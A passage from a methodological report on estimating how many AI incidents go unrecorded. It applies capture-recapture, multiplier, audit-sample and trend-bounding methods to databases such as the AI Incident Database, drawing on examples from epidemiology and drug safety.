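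Silverman, one of the original estimators, had meanwhile published evidence that the estimates were unstable. *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) applied several methods to the same UK data.

| Method | Lists | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | Five | 23,000 | 10,400–33,300 |
| Bayesian model averaging | Four, without reports from the public | 11,400 | 9,500–13,500 |
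| Latent classes | Five | 22,000 | 15,100–35,200 |
| Latent classes | Four, without reports from the public | 12,000 | 10,100–14,500 |

The difference came from the list of reports from the public. Those reports often lacked the details needed to match them with other lists, and nobody on that list was also on the local authorities' list. In the Dutch data, combining the two smallest of six lists raised the stepwise estimate from 60,300 to 146,000. Silverman proposed a Bayesian method that shrinks interactions towards zero and drops the weak ones. It gave an estimate of about 12,300 victims for the UK, but it also assumes no three-way interactions, so it doesn't resolve the objection to that assumption.

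Binette and Steorts tested the methods against known totals by treating one list as the whole population and estimating its size from the other lists. For example, the UK local authorities knew of 94 victims, 40 of whom were also on other lists, so a good method should use those 40 to estimate a total of about 94. Across 11 such tests, the 95% intervals contained the true number 60% to 90% of the time, depending on the method. Estimates were typically 16% to 41% too low, and a model that assumed the lists were independent did about as well as the others.

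Binette and Steorts found these results encouraging, but acknowledged that the test excludes the hardest cases, since everyone in it is known to at least one organisation. They also found that one modern method's narrow interval for the UK data "appears to be a fluke". Adding or removing a few victims widened it to about four to 12 times the number of known victims, or roughly 11,000 to 33,000.

The critics showed that the published range of 10,000 to 13,000 was much too narrow, but they did not show that the true number lies outside it. Their suggested replacement also has a weakness, because the number of known victims rises when the authorities search harder. That would be a serious problem for AI incidents, where reporting rules, editors and press interest are all changing quickly.

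### Three databases that depend on the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID), AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, AIM, are the obvious three lists to use for AI incidents. The corpus that Allmendinger and colleagues built from them would let an analyst count the incidents in each of the seven groups. But all three databases depend on news coverage, and a log-linear model cannot correct for that.

In the earlier example, the press covered 200 of 1,000 incidents, and the AIID recorded 60% of those 200 and AIAAIC 70%. If AIM independently recorded 50% of them, the seven counts would be:

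| Recorded on | Incidents |
|---|---|
| All three | 42 |
| AIID and AIAAIC only | 42 |
| AIID and AIM only | 18 |
| AIAAIC and AIM only | 28 |
| AIID only | 18 |
| AIAAIC only | 28 |
| AIM only | 12 |

The formula gives 12 unseen incidents and a total of 200, so it still misses the 800 that the press never covered. Among incidents on AIM, the odds ratio between the AIID and AIAAIC is exactly 1, so an analyst would conclude that the two are independent. Among incidents not on AIM, which include the 800, the true odds ratio is about 68. The analyst cannot detect this difference from the recorded incidents, and adding more databases built from the news would not reveal it.

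Replacing one news database with a list from another source can solve the problem. If hospital records replaced AIM and caught 30% of the 1,000 incidents, with the same rate for those the press had covered and those it had not, the formula would give exactly 1,000. The analyst would see the dependence between the AIID and AIAAIC because the hospital list would include many incidents that both had missed. This would work only for harms that send people to hospital, and only if press coverage did not make hospitals more likely to record a case.

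Chao's lower bound is no more reliable for the three news databases. AIM alone supplied about two thirds of the merged corpus, so the databases have very different chances of recording an incident. As in the example with rates of 60%, 10% and 10%, the estimate could be well above the true number of press-covered incidents missing from all three, and it would still exclude incidents the press never covered.

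### Counting articles instead of lists

An analyst with only one database might instead try using the number of articles about each incident. Each article would count as a separate capture, and the analyst would estimate how many incidents have no articles from the number that have one or two. The AIID seems to suit this method because its editors attach articles to each incident. Richards and colleagues analysed a March 2025 copy that held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between one and 58 reports per incident.

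Some incidents attract dozens of articles and others barely any, so it is plainly wrong to assume that reports arrive independently and at the same rate for every incident. Under that assumption, an average of 4.9 reports per recorded incident would imply that the database was missing only about seven incidents. Chao's method allows for differences between incidents. When there is no fixed number of lists, it estimates the minimum number of missing incidents as the square of the number of incidents with one report, divided by twice the number with two.

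But the number of reports also depends on when people stop searching. One article is enough for the editors to create an incident, so a volunteer who submits one has little reason to look for a second. Most submitters stop at one report, and Richards and colleagues found that the most active were current or former editors. An incident with a single report may therefore have been covered in dozens of other articles that nobody submitted.

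Suppose 400 incidents have one report and 150 have two. Chao's formula gives at least 400² ÷ (2 × 150), or about 533, missing incidents. If an editor then finds a second article for 200 of the 400, there are 200 incidents with one report and 350 with two. The formula now gives about 57, although the editor has found no new incidents.

Treating each article as a separate list makes the estimate too low, because articles are not independent. Newspapers reprint the same agency story, and a trial can produce new coverage years after the harm. Treating each contributor as a separate list instead makes the estimate too high, because people who see that an incident is already in the database may not submit it again.

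## Measuring the reporting share against an outside benchmark

News-based databases can't reveal harms that the press never covered, however many of them an analyst combines. An outside benchmark can. A benchmark is a source complete enough to measure a list's reporting share, such as hospital records or the crash reports that a regulator demands by law. The analyst looks up each benchmark incident in the list, works out what fraction of them it holds, and divides the list's count by that fraction:

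**estimated incidents = incidents on the list ÷ reporting share**

Epidemiologists use the multiplier method, which divides the number of reported cases by the share of cases that get reported. Suppose hospitals in one state treated 200 people hurt by robotaxis, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) holds 50 of those cases. The reporting share is 25%, so the multiplier is four. If the database has 130 such injuries for the whole country, the estimate is 520. This assumes that the reporting share is the same nationwide as in that state. Errors in the share matter most when it is small. Using 20% instead of 25% would raise the estimate by a quarter, while using 5% instead of 10% would double it.

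Public health agencies use this method routinely. *New Methodology for Estimating the Burden of Infectious Diseases in Europe* describes multipliers obtained by comparing community studies or blood surveys with the cases that doctors had reported. Each disease needs its own multiplier, ideally a separate one for each country, age group and sex, but for most diseases the researchers had only rough ratios.

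Where no single benchmark exists, an analyst can sometimes calculate the reporting share from its parts. For three gut infections in Australia, *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections* multiplied the proportion of patients who see a doctor, the proportion of those who are tested, the test's sensitivity and the completeness of notification. An AI version would replace the invented rates used earlier for the six filters between a harm and a record with measured ones. For voice-clone fraud, this would mean measuring how many victims realise the voice was fake, how many of those tell anyone, and how many of their stories reach a database.

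### Why a count can't supply its own share

One alternative to an outside benchmark is to try to estimate the reporting share from the database's own counts with a statistical model. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) examines the limits of such a model. The model assumes that the true number of incidents in a given place and period follows a Poisson distribution with average λ. Each incident is recorded with probability π, so the recorded number follows a binomial distribution given the true number. It follows that the recorded count is itself Poisson, with average π × λ.

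| Reporting share (π) | Average incidents a month (λ) | Average records a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 30 |

All three rows predict the same records, with the same month-to-month variation, so a longer series of counts wouldn't help distinguish them. In statistical terms, the counts identify only the product of the incident rate and the reporting share.

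Stoner and colleagues add predictors to each layer. Some, such as unemployment, explain why one region has more cases than another, and others explain why one region records a larger share of its cases. If the analyst puts each predictor in the right layer, the model can estimate how much the reporting share differs between regions. To set the share's overall level, the analyst has to supply a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before the analyst sees the counts.

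They applied the model to tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil from 2012 to 2014. They based their prior on World Health Organization estimates that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of its cases in those three years. They centred it on about 88% and made it wide enough to allow for roughly 70% to 96%. The results suggest that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unrecorded each year. Regions where fewer than 10% of patients began treatment within a day recorded their cases about two thirds as often as regions where more than 90% did.

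The model spread an outside estimate across the regions but couldn't have produced it. The World Health Organization's figures came from inventory studies, which are themselves a kind of benchmark. Stoner and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong prior. In simulations where the true average share was 50%, a prior centred on 65% made the results only slightly worse, and the estimate moved part of the way back towards 50%. But a narrow prior far from the truth gave intervals that often missed the true counts. They found that including some complete counts reduced the error more than narrowing the prior did.

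An analyst who tried this with AI incidents would have trouble with both the predictors and the prior. The number of chatbot users in a country should affect how many incidents happen there, while the number of English-language newspapers should affect how many get recorded. A country's wealth probably affects both, and the model can't determine which layer it belongs in. The prior is a problem because nobody has a figure for AI like the World Health Organization's. If the share for some type of harm could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, then 100 records imply between 500 and 100,000 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues recommend publishing no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, as this one does.

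A model that also corrects for reporting delay still can't estimate the reporting share from the counts alone. The model in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) covers both delay and under-reporting, but it needs an informative prior to distinguish a high reporting share of few incidents from a low share of many.

### The AI Incident Database against California's crash reports

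Self-driving cars are the one area of AI where an incident list can be compared with a legally required record over several years. California requires every company that tests the cars on public roads to report its collisions, under threat of penalty. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of these collisions with monthly counts of vehicle incidents in the AIID.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
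| Length of the comparison | 85 months, ending February 2025 |
| AIID incidents in a month | 0 to 4 |
| California collisions in a month | 0 to 22 |
| Correlation in the same month | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation at any lag up to six months | 0.199, with the AIID two months behind |
| Months in which both series were in the same phase | 15.3%, against 9.7% expected by chance (kappa 0.062) |
| Dates when the AIID's level shifted | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |
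| Dates when California's level shifted | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

Some of the paper's details are inconsistent. It gives the starting month as January 2019, which would make 74 months rather than 85. It also reports that California had at least one collision in every month from then on, so the range probably shouldn't start at zero.

None of the correlations was statistically significant. The highest came at a lag of two months, which would fit the press being slow to notice crashes, but it was still weak. Delayed press coverage therefore can't be the main reason the two series differ.

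A database that records few events will follow the true number only loosely, though, so a correlation of 1 would be the wrong standard. Suppose California averages nine collisions a month with a standard deviation of five, and the AIID records a random 7% of them. The expected correlation is then about 0.4, and with 85 months of data, a correlation as low as 0.123 would be unlikely. Either the share that the AIID recorded changed from month to month, or many of its incidents were not California collisions.

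Abraham and colleagues sort months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count is and whether it is rising. In 46 of the 85 months the AIID had no vehicle incidents, which put it in a phase that California's series never entered. The two series could therefore have matched in at most 39 months, and they matched in 13. Even perfect agreement in those 39 would have given a kappa of only about 0.4, so much of the disagreement comes from months when the AIID had no vehicle incidents but California still had crashes.

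Multiplying the AIID's counts by a fixed number fails most clearly for Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended its operations in October 2023. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero, but the AIID's average count was slightly higher over the next six months than over the previous six, so the multiplied counts would have missed the drop. The rise was not statistically significant, though Abraham and colleagues attribute it to the burst of press coverage.

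Abraham and colleagues divided the AIID's incidents by the miles that test cars drove in California from December 2020 to November 2024. There were 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years, while the raw count stayed flat. They suggest that growth in driving, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents. That may be right, but the decline is weak evidence for it because it is so uncertain (p = 0.274). The calculation also compares miles driven only in California with incidents that were not all in California.

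### When the two sources cover different events

The AIID set includes Teslas on driver assistance, which have a human at the wheel and fall outside California's reporting rules for self-driving tests. It also includes events in other states, such as the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Abraham and colleagues list the three incidents in the set with the highest severity rating. Only one, in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, is a collision of the kind California counts. The other two are a navigation app that sent drivers towards a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misdescribed its software. Abraham and colleagues date the Cruise collision to January 2023 in the list but to October elsewhere in the paper.

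They excluded Teslas and events outside California only later in the paper, when they read the reports by hand to see whether an informed person could spot changes in the industry. They picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's first in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. This is a reasonable use of the database, but it does not estimate the reporting share, and it was not a blind test because they already knew how the industry had developed.

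The paper can't provide a reporting share because it compares monthly totals without checking which AIID incidents are in California's file. Its AIID set has 75 incidents from 2014 to 2025, and its California file has 793 collisions. Dividing 75 by 793 gives 9.5%, but this isn't the reporting share because some of the 75 incidents may not be in the California file. If only 40 of them were collisions of test cars in California, the share could be no more than about 5%.

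Drug safety researchers have had the same problem. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared side effects reported to the UK's medicines regulator with hospital admissions for the same conditions, aligning the two sources by time, place and diagnosis. Depending on the reaction, the number of reports was between 0% and 130% of the number of admissions. For fatal reactions the range was 7% to 168%. A reporting share can't exceed 100%, so at the upper end the reports must have included cases missing from the hospital figures. The same error could go unnoticed in ratios below 100%.

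To measure the share properly, an analyst would restrict the AIID to collisions of test cars in California and look for each one in the state's file by date, street and company. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Outcome of the collision | In California's file | Also in the AIID | Reporting share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 80 | 20 | 25% | 4 |
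| Property damage only | 520 | 10 | 1.9% | 52 |
| All collisions | 600 | 30 | 5% | 20 |

The separate rows matter when the analyst applies the result to another state. Suppose the AIID has 15 injury crashes and two damage-only crashes from that state. The overall multiplier gives 17 × 20 = 340 crashes. The separate multipliers give 15 × 4 + 2 × 52 = 164, less than half as many, because injuries make up a larger share of this state's records than of California's.

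An incomplete benchmark still gives the right share if the collisions it lacks were just as likely to be in the AIID as the ones it includes. But journalists can read the state's reports and write about them, so the measured share would probably be too high. Analysts should also search the state's file for the AIID's collisions, since any that belong there but are missing are evidence of a gap in the benchmark.

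### Auditing a random sample

An analyst can avoid these dependencies by creating the benchmark. They take a random sample of everything that could have had an incident, examine each item closely, and count how many of the incidents they find are already on the list. Statisticians at Emory University and elsewhere call this sample an anchor stream. The list doesn't have to be representative, because the sample is drawn at random.

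Suppose a government keeps a register of 10,000 AI deployments in its agencies, and a public list includes incidents from 120 of those deployments. Auditors choose 500 deployments at random and find that 40 have had an incident. The public list includes incidents from six of those 40.

| | Audited | Not audited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 6 | 114 | 120 |
| Not on the list, incident found | 34 | unknown | unknown |
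| Not on the list, no incident | 460 | unknown | unknown |
| **Total** | **500** | **9,500** | **10,000** |

The list had six of the 40 incidents the audit found, so its reporting share is 15%, and 120 ÷ 0.15 gives 800 deployments with incidents. This is the two-list estimate, with the audit as the second list. The audit alone also gives 800, because 40 in 500 is 8%, and 8% of 10,000 is 800. The two estimates match exactly only because the example's numbers were chosen that way.

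The audit alone is a better basis for estimating the total than the reporting share because it is much more precise. With only six shared incidents, the 95% interval for the share runs from 5.7% to 29.8%, which puts the total anywhere from about 400 to 2,100. The audit alone gives a range of about 580 to 1,070. The share is useful for correcting the list in later years without an audit, but the corrected totals should then be reported with the uncertainty from its wide interval.

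*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combines the list and the audit more efficiently. The 120 listed incidents are already known, so the audit is needed only for the other 9,880 deployments. Of the 494 audited deployments not on the list, 34 (6.9%) had incidents. Applying that rate to all 9,880 gives 680 incidents, and adding the 120 listed ones gives 800 again. The interval narrows only slightly, to about 600 to 1,060, because the list is so incomplete. A list with 60% of the incidents would cut the margin of error by more than a third.

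Doerfler and colleagues used the method to count breast cancer recurrences among 1,029 patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported 64 usable recurrences. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 12 of which were among the 64.

| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the list and the sample | 159.0 | 120–263 |
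| Random sample alone | 159.5 | 113–206 |
| Combined estimate | 161.5 | 130–204 |

The hospital reports had therefore included about 40% of the recurrences. Checking also depended on judgment, since the reviewers rejected three cases that an earlier check had confirmed under the same protocol. Auditors could disagree at least as often about whether software had caused a wrong decision.

The outside benchmark should come from a random sample, not from volunteers or deployments that people have complained about. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) simulates a community of 500 people in which 100 have a disease. Of the 157 who come forward for testing, 51 test positive, and applying that rate to the whole community gives an estimate of 162 cases. A random sample of 50 people finds 11 cases, which gives an estimate of 110.

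*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) recommends drawing the audit sample at the end of the period, when the list is complete and the audit can't influence it. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) warns that the two sets of diagnoses must be strictly independent. For AI, auditors therefore shouldn't see the list until they have reached their own findings. If they knew which deployments were on it, they would probably look harder at those, and the list would seem more complete than it is.

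If auditors miss listed and unlisted incidents at the same rate, the audit-only estimate falls but the overlap estimate stays about the same. For example, if they miss a fifth of each, they will find about 32 incidents instead of 40, and the audit alone gives an estimate of 640. The overlap still gives about 800, because the auditors also find a fifth fewer of the listed incidents. A large gap between the estimates can therefore be a sign of a weak audit, although chance could also produce one when the overlap is small.

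Audits are expensive when harms are rare. If one deployment in 1,000 has had an incident, an audit of 500 will find nothing about 60% of the time. An auditor can find more incidents on the same budget by dividing the register into groups, such as benefit decisions and office chatbots, and sampling the riskier group more heavily. Doerfler and colleagues note that the method works with such groups as long as the analyst can also sort the listed incidents into them. The method also works with several lists if the analyst merges them into one.

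The larger obstacle is that many uses of AI have no complete register to sample from. Cancer patients are on record, and a government could list the AI systems its agencies use, but nobody has a list of every small business that uses a chatbot or every person with an image generator. A random audit can measure the reporting share for benefit decisions in a state that opens its files, but not for deepfakes made at home.

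### Asking the public

Where no register of deployments exists, a survey may instead draw a random sample from a population register and ask people about harm directly. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* distinguishes sick people who never see a doctor from those who see one but aren't counted, and it sometimes uses a separate multiplier for each group. The same division makes sense for AI harms. If 20% of surveyed victims complained to a company, and an audit finds that 5% of the company's complaints reach a database, the reporting share is 1%.

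A survey is a poor benchmark for rare harms, because a few mistaken answers can outnumber the real victims. Suppose one adult in 1,000 lost money to a voice-clone scam last year, in a country with 50 million adults. A survey of 5,000 adults would include about five victims. If one person in 200 wrongly answers yes, the survey would also count about 25 false cases, and the estimate would be 300,000 victims instead of 50,000. A database with 500 of the real cases would appear to have a reporting share of 0.17%, when the true share is 1%.

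People may remember a scam from two years ago as last year's. If a quarter of the events that people place in the past year are older, and nobody forgets a recent one, the estimate will be a third too high. People may also blame AI for a scam by a good human mimic, and victims of a real voice clone may never suspect that AI was involved.

The survey question also has to describe the same event as the list. "Have you been harmed by AI?" leaves each person to decide what counts as harm and as AI. It would be better to ask whether anyone phoned pretending to be a relative and asked for money, whether the respondent paid, and what made them think the voice was artificial. Asking only about the call would measure exposure, because most people who receive one lose nothing. Mengesha and colleagues suggest using surveys to estimate how many people encounter voice-clone scams, which would also measure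 exposure.

Units can differ too, because one AIID record may cover many victims, while a survey counts each victim. The analyst has to estimate the number of victims in each record before dividing the database's count by the survey's.

### What drug reporting shows about multipliers

Medicine has compared voluntary reports with better sources for decades. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, which implies multiplying the reported count by about 17 to estimate the true total. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% went unreported, so the multiplier could easily be 6 or 50.

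Severe drug reactions were often, but not always, reported at a higher rate than others. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for serious reactions. In 19 studies of specific severe reactions to specific drugs, it was 85%. This evidence is a reason not to assume that nearly all AI incidents involving serious injury are on record.

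*The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) studied the US system to which doctors, manufacturers and patients report problems after vaccination. The study divided the number of reports of a condition per dose by the rate of that condition in the medical records of about nine million people. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, gives two further examples for severe skin reactions, including one for toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away.

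| Event | Share reported | Multiplier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | Under 1% | Over 100 | Earlier study cited by Miller and colleagues |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis in Canada | 4% | 25 | *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* |
| Severe allergic reaction to seasonal flu vaccine | 13% | 7.7 | Miller and colleagues |
| Bowel obstruction after rotavirus vaccine | 47% | 2.1 | Earlier study cited by Miller and colleagues |
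| Polio caused by the oral vaccine | 68% | 1.5 | Earlier study cited by Miller and colleagues |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 71.6% | 1.4 | *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* |
| Severe allergic reaction to the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine | 76% | 1.3 | Miller and colleagues |

Severity explains some of these differences, but not the one between the two flu vaccines, because the condition is the same for both. Miller and colleagues suggest that reporting was higher in 2009 because the authorities were urging doctors to report. Reporting also varied for Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. After the pandemic vaccine, the reporting system received 15% of the expected cases among civilian men aged 17 to 44 and 55% among men of the same age in the US military, which has its own reporting policy. If a new law or publicity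 can change the share that much, a multiplier measured for AI incidents in 2024 may be wrong for 2026.

A benchmark can also contain too few cases to give a useful reporting share. Miller and colleagues calculated a share of 64% for Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination against human papillomavirus, but the benchmark contained a single case among 2.8 million doses. By chance alone, the true rate could be five times higher than the observed rate, which would lower the share to about 11%. The true rate could also be so much lower that the share would exceed 100%. A benchmark of deaths linked to chatbots would have the same problem if it covered only one city or hospital.

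Within one database, the share of events reported can change differently for different levels of severity. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, studied 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about surgical robots. The yearly number of reports rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, far faster than the number of operations. Deaths and injuries stayed near 83 per 100,000 operations, while the rate for all events, mostly malfunctions, roughly doubled at the end of the period. Either the robots malfunctioned more often without harming patients more often, or manufacturers became more willing to report malfunctions. The researchers assumed that few deaths and injuries went unreported because the law requires manufacturers to report them, but they had no outside source to test this. They also found 160 reports of injuries filed under "malfunction"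 or "other", so an analyst who wants a multiplier for each level of severity has to read the reports as well as their labels.

A single multiplier for all AI harms would go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example of robotaxi crashes and wrongful benefit refusals, the database held 859 records of 101,000 incidents, so the overall multiplier is about 118. Applying it to the 1,550 records held after crashes doubled gives about 182,000 incidents, when the true number is 102,000. Separate multipliers of 1.4 for crashes and about 600 for refusals would give the right answer, but estimating the second would require an audit of the agency's files.

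## Turning corrected counts into rates and trends

An analyst who can't estimate how many incidents happened may still estimate how fast they are growing. If a list records a constant 10% of incidents each year and its count rises from 100 to 150, the true number rose from 1,000 to 1,500. If the list records only 2%, the true number rose from 5,000 to 7,500. Growth is 50% either way, because the reporting share cancels when the analyst divides one count by the other. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods.

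The share doesn't cancel if it changes. If the list records 10% of incidents in the first year and 15% in the second, the counts of 100 and 150 both stand for 1,000 incidents, and the growth is entirely in reporting. In general:

**true growth factor = recorded growth factor ÷ change in the reporting share**

The change in the share is the later share divided by the earlier one, here 1.5.

### Bounds on a trend

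An analyst rarely knows how much the share changed but may be able to defend a range. In partial identification, an approach developed by the economist Charles Manski, the researcher reports every answer consistent with the data and a few stated assumptions, rather than adding assumptions to reach a single answer. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose such bounds for AI incident databases, which over-represent highly visible events, but leave the calculation to future work.

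If records grew by 50% and the share of incidents recorded changed by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5, true growth lies between zero (1.5 ÷ 1.5) and 88% (1.5 ÷ 0.8). Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a factor of 1.55.

| Change in the AIID's reporting share | True growth, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% |
| 1 (no change) | 55% |
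| 1.25 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 4% |
| 2 | −22% |

With the same range of 0.8 to 1.5, the true number of incidents grew by between 4% and 94%. The lower end depends on the assumed ceiling of 1.5. If the share of incidents reported rose by more than 55%, the true number fell. The share is more likely to have risen than fallen. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the AIID editor Daniel Atherton attributes part of the increase in recorded incidents to greater media scrutiny of AI.

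Reporting delay could also affect the growth estimate, although the two yearly totals probably come from about the same stage of reporting. If the fraction of 2025 records that had arrived was only 0.8 times the fraction for 2024, the upper end would rise to 1.55 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8), or growth of 143%.

A change in the mix of incidents also moves the overall share. Srivastava and Sah suggest the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain an observed ratio by itself. For a ratio of 1.55, it is about 2.5. If newsworthy incidents were 2.5 times as likely as others to enter the database, for example, they would have to grow from 40% of all incidents to 100% to produce the AIID's rise without any real growth. That seems unlikely, but the gap between types of harm can be far wider. In the earlier invented example, a robotaxi crash was about 400 times as likely to be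 on file as a wrongly refused benefit, so crashes would only have to grow from 1% of incidents to 1.7%.

Bounds are therefore more useful for one type of harm at a time, and most informative when the recorded change is large. Booth reports that incidents in which malicious actors used AI have risen eightfold since 2022. Even if the reporting share for these incidents had grown by 50% in each of the three years, more than tripling overall, the true number of incidents would still have grown about 2.4 times.

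Using each incident type's proportion of the total can also cancel the share of incidents that get reported. MIT's tracker uses a language model to sort AIID incidents by type. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger proportion of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while failures of capability or robustness made up a smaller one. These proportions stay the same if a new editor increases the count of every type by the same factor, but press interest in deepfakes can change them. MIT describes the tracker's trends as indicative only.

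### Combining the delay and overlap corrections

The most recent period needs a correction for late records as well as for missing ones, and the order of the two corrections matters. In the earlier example, list A held 400 incidents, list B held 300, and 120 were on both, for an estimated total of 1,000. Suppose an analyst checks the lists when only half of each list's records have arrived.

| Delays | On A so far | On B so far | On both so far | Estimated total |
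|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both lists complete) | 400 | 300 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Independent | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Partly shared | 200 | 150 | 45 | 667 |
| Fully shared | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 |

If the delays are independent, an incident that belongs on both lists has a one in four chance of being on both already. The overlap falls to 30, and the estimate stays at 1,000. If both lists add an incident only after the same newspaper article appears, the two records arrive together. Half of the overlap is recorded, and the estimate falls to 500. Incidents that nobody has written about yet are missing from both lists, just like incidents that nobody will ever write about.

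An analyst who estimates the total first and then doubles it for delay gets the right answer if the delays are fully shared, but gets 2,000 if they are independent. A safer method is to first complete the three counts (the two lists and their overlap), each with its own reporting triangle, and then apply the two-list formula. A match enters the overlap's triangle only when the later of its two records arrives. Doubling the overlap along with the lists would be wrong for independent delays, because it gives 400 × 300 ÷ 60, or 2,000 again.

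The overlap often contains too few incidents for its own reporting triangle. The analyst can then estimate list A's reporting share from older incidents, for which both lists are nearly complete, and divide A's nowcast by that share. This assumes that the share hasn't changed since. Skipping the step is risky for the AIID and AIAAIC, because both rely on the press and probably share much of their delay. The latest estimates would then be too low, and the series would end in a false decline.

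The exposure adjustment comes after the delay correction, because dividing half a month's records by a full month of driving makes the cars look twice as safe as they are. Abraham and colleagues correct for delay first, then exposure, then media attention.

### Dividing by exposure

Rates are easiest to calculate for robotaxis, since crash reports are mandatory and miles are a natural measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes of cars with automated driving in US federal records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that such cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles while the number of crashes nearly doubled.

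The mileage is the weak part, because the industry's published total ended in May 2025. To extend it, the researchers estimated that Waymo, the largest operator, had driven 170 million miles by December and divided by Waymo's share of all driverless miles. They averaged two figures for that share, 49% from industry mileage and 68% from crash reports. The 68% figure is reliable only if Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other operators' cars. Using 49% alone gives about 4.4 crashes per million miles in 2025, and using 68% alone gives about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the rate fell with either share.

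### Deepfakes, GitHub stars and a break in 2022

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of deepfake software as a stand-in. They chose eight open-source tools for swapping faces or cloning voices and added up their stars, which are bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of use. For media attention, they used Google Trends' index of how often people search for "deepfake".

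They then fitted a regression to 296 AIID deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025:

**log(expected incidents) = constant + a × time + b × time² + c × attention + log(exposure)**

Exposure has no coefficient because the model assumes that incidents are proportional to it, so twice the stars means twice the incidents. The estimate of *c* was 0.633, which means that a month with search interest one standard deviation above average (about 24 points on a scale of 100) would have 1.88 times as many incidents, other things being equal. The estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). The 95% interval for the multiplier runs from about 0.85 to 4.2, so the data are consistent with attention having no effect and with a fourfold increase.

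Abraham and colleagues subtracted the logarithm of the predicted count from the logarithm of the actual count and looked for abrupt changes in the difference. They found a break in March 2022, after which the difference stayed above its average for 43 months. They interpret this as a lasting rise in risk that began about a year before the surge in the raw counts.

The rise is hard to doubt. The AIID had about one deepfake incident every four months before the break and 6.5 a month after it, and a low period was followed by a high one under every setting the researchers considered plausible. The date is much less certain. The break moves to February 2022 if the weight of stars halves every six or 12 months, and to September 2021 in a check with the original 24 months. In a version with more segments, the remainder doesn't rise clearly above its average until January 2023. Abraham and colleagues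 link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but this doesn't fit well with their own list of tools, where they credit Roop with an explosion of interest in 2023.

The remainder is also a poor measure of risk. Because the regression includes time and time squared, it removes any smooth growth in deepfake harm, and the remainder shows only whether a month was above or below the fitted curve. The 60 months before the break contain only about 14 incidents. Most of those months had none, and because zero has no logarithm, their values depend on the small number substituted for it.

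The small numbers also undermine a finding about policy. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 with the three months after, and report that risk fell sharply. At the incident rate at that time, each three-month window would contain about one incident or none.

Stars are a weak stand-in for exposure because they measure interest in code, and many people make deepfakes without touching any code. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026. None of that use would appear in the star counts of the eight tools. The choice of denominator matters most at the end of the series. From February to September 2025 the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any segment, but the remainder was close to its average because stars had grown so much. Abraham and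 colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the denominator had just grown faster than the incidents.

### Does removing attention also remove harm?

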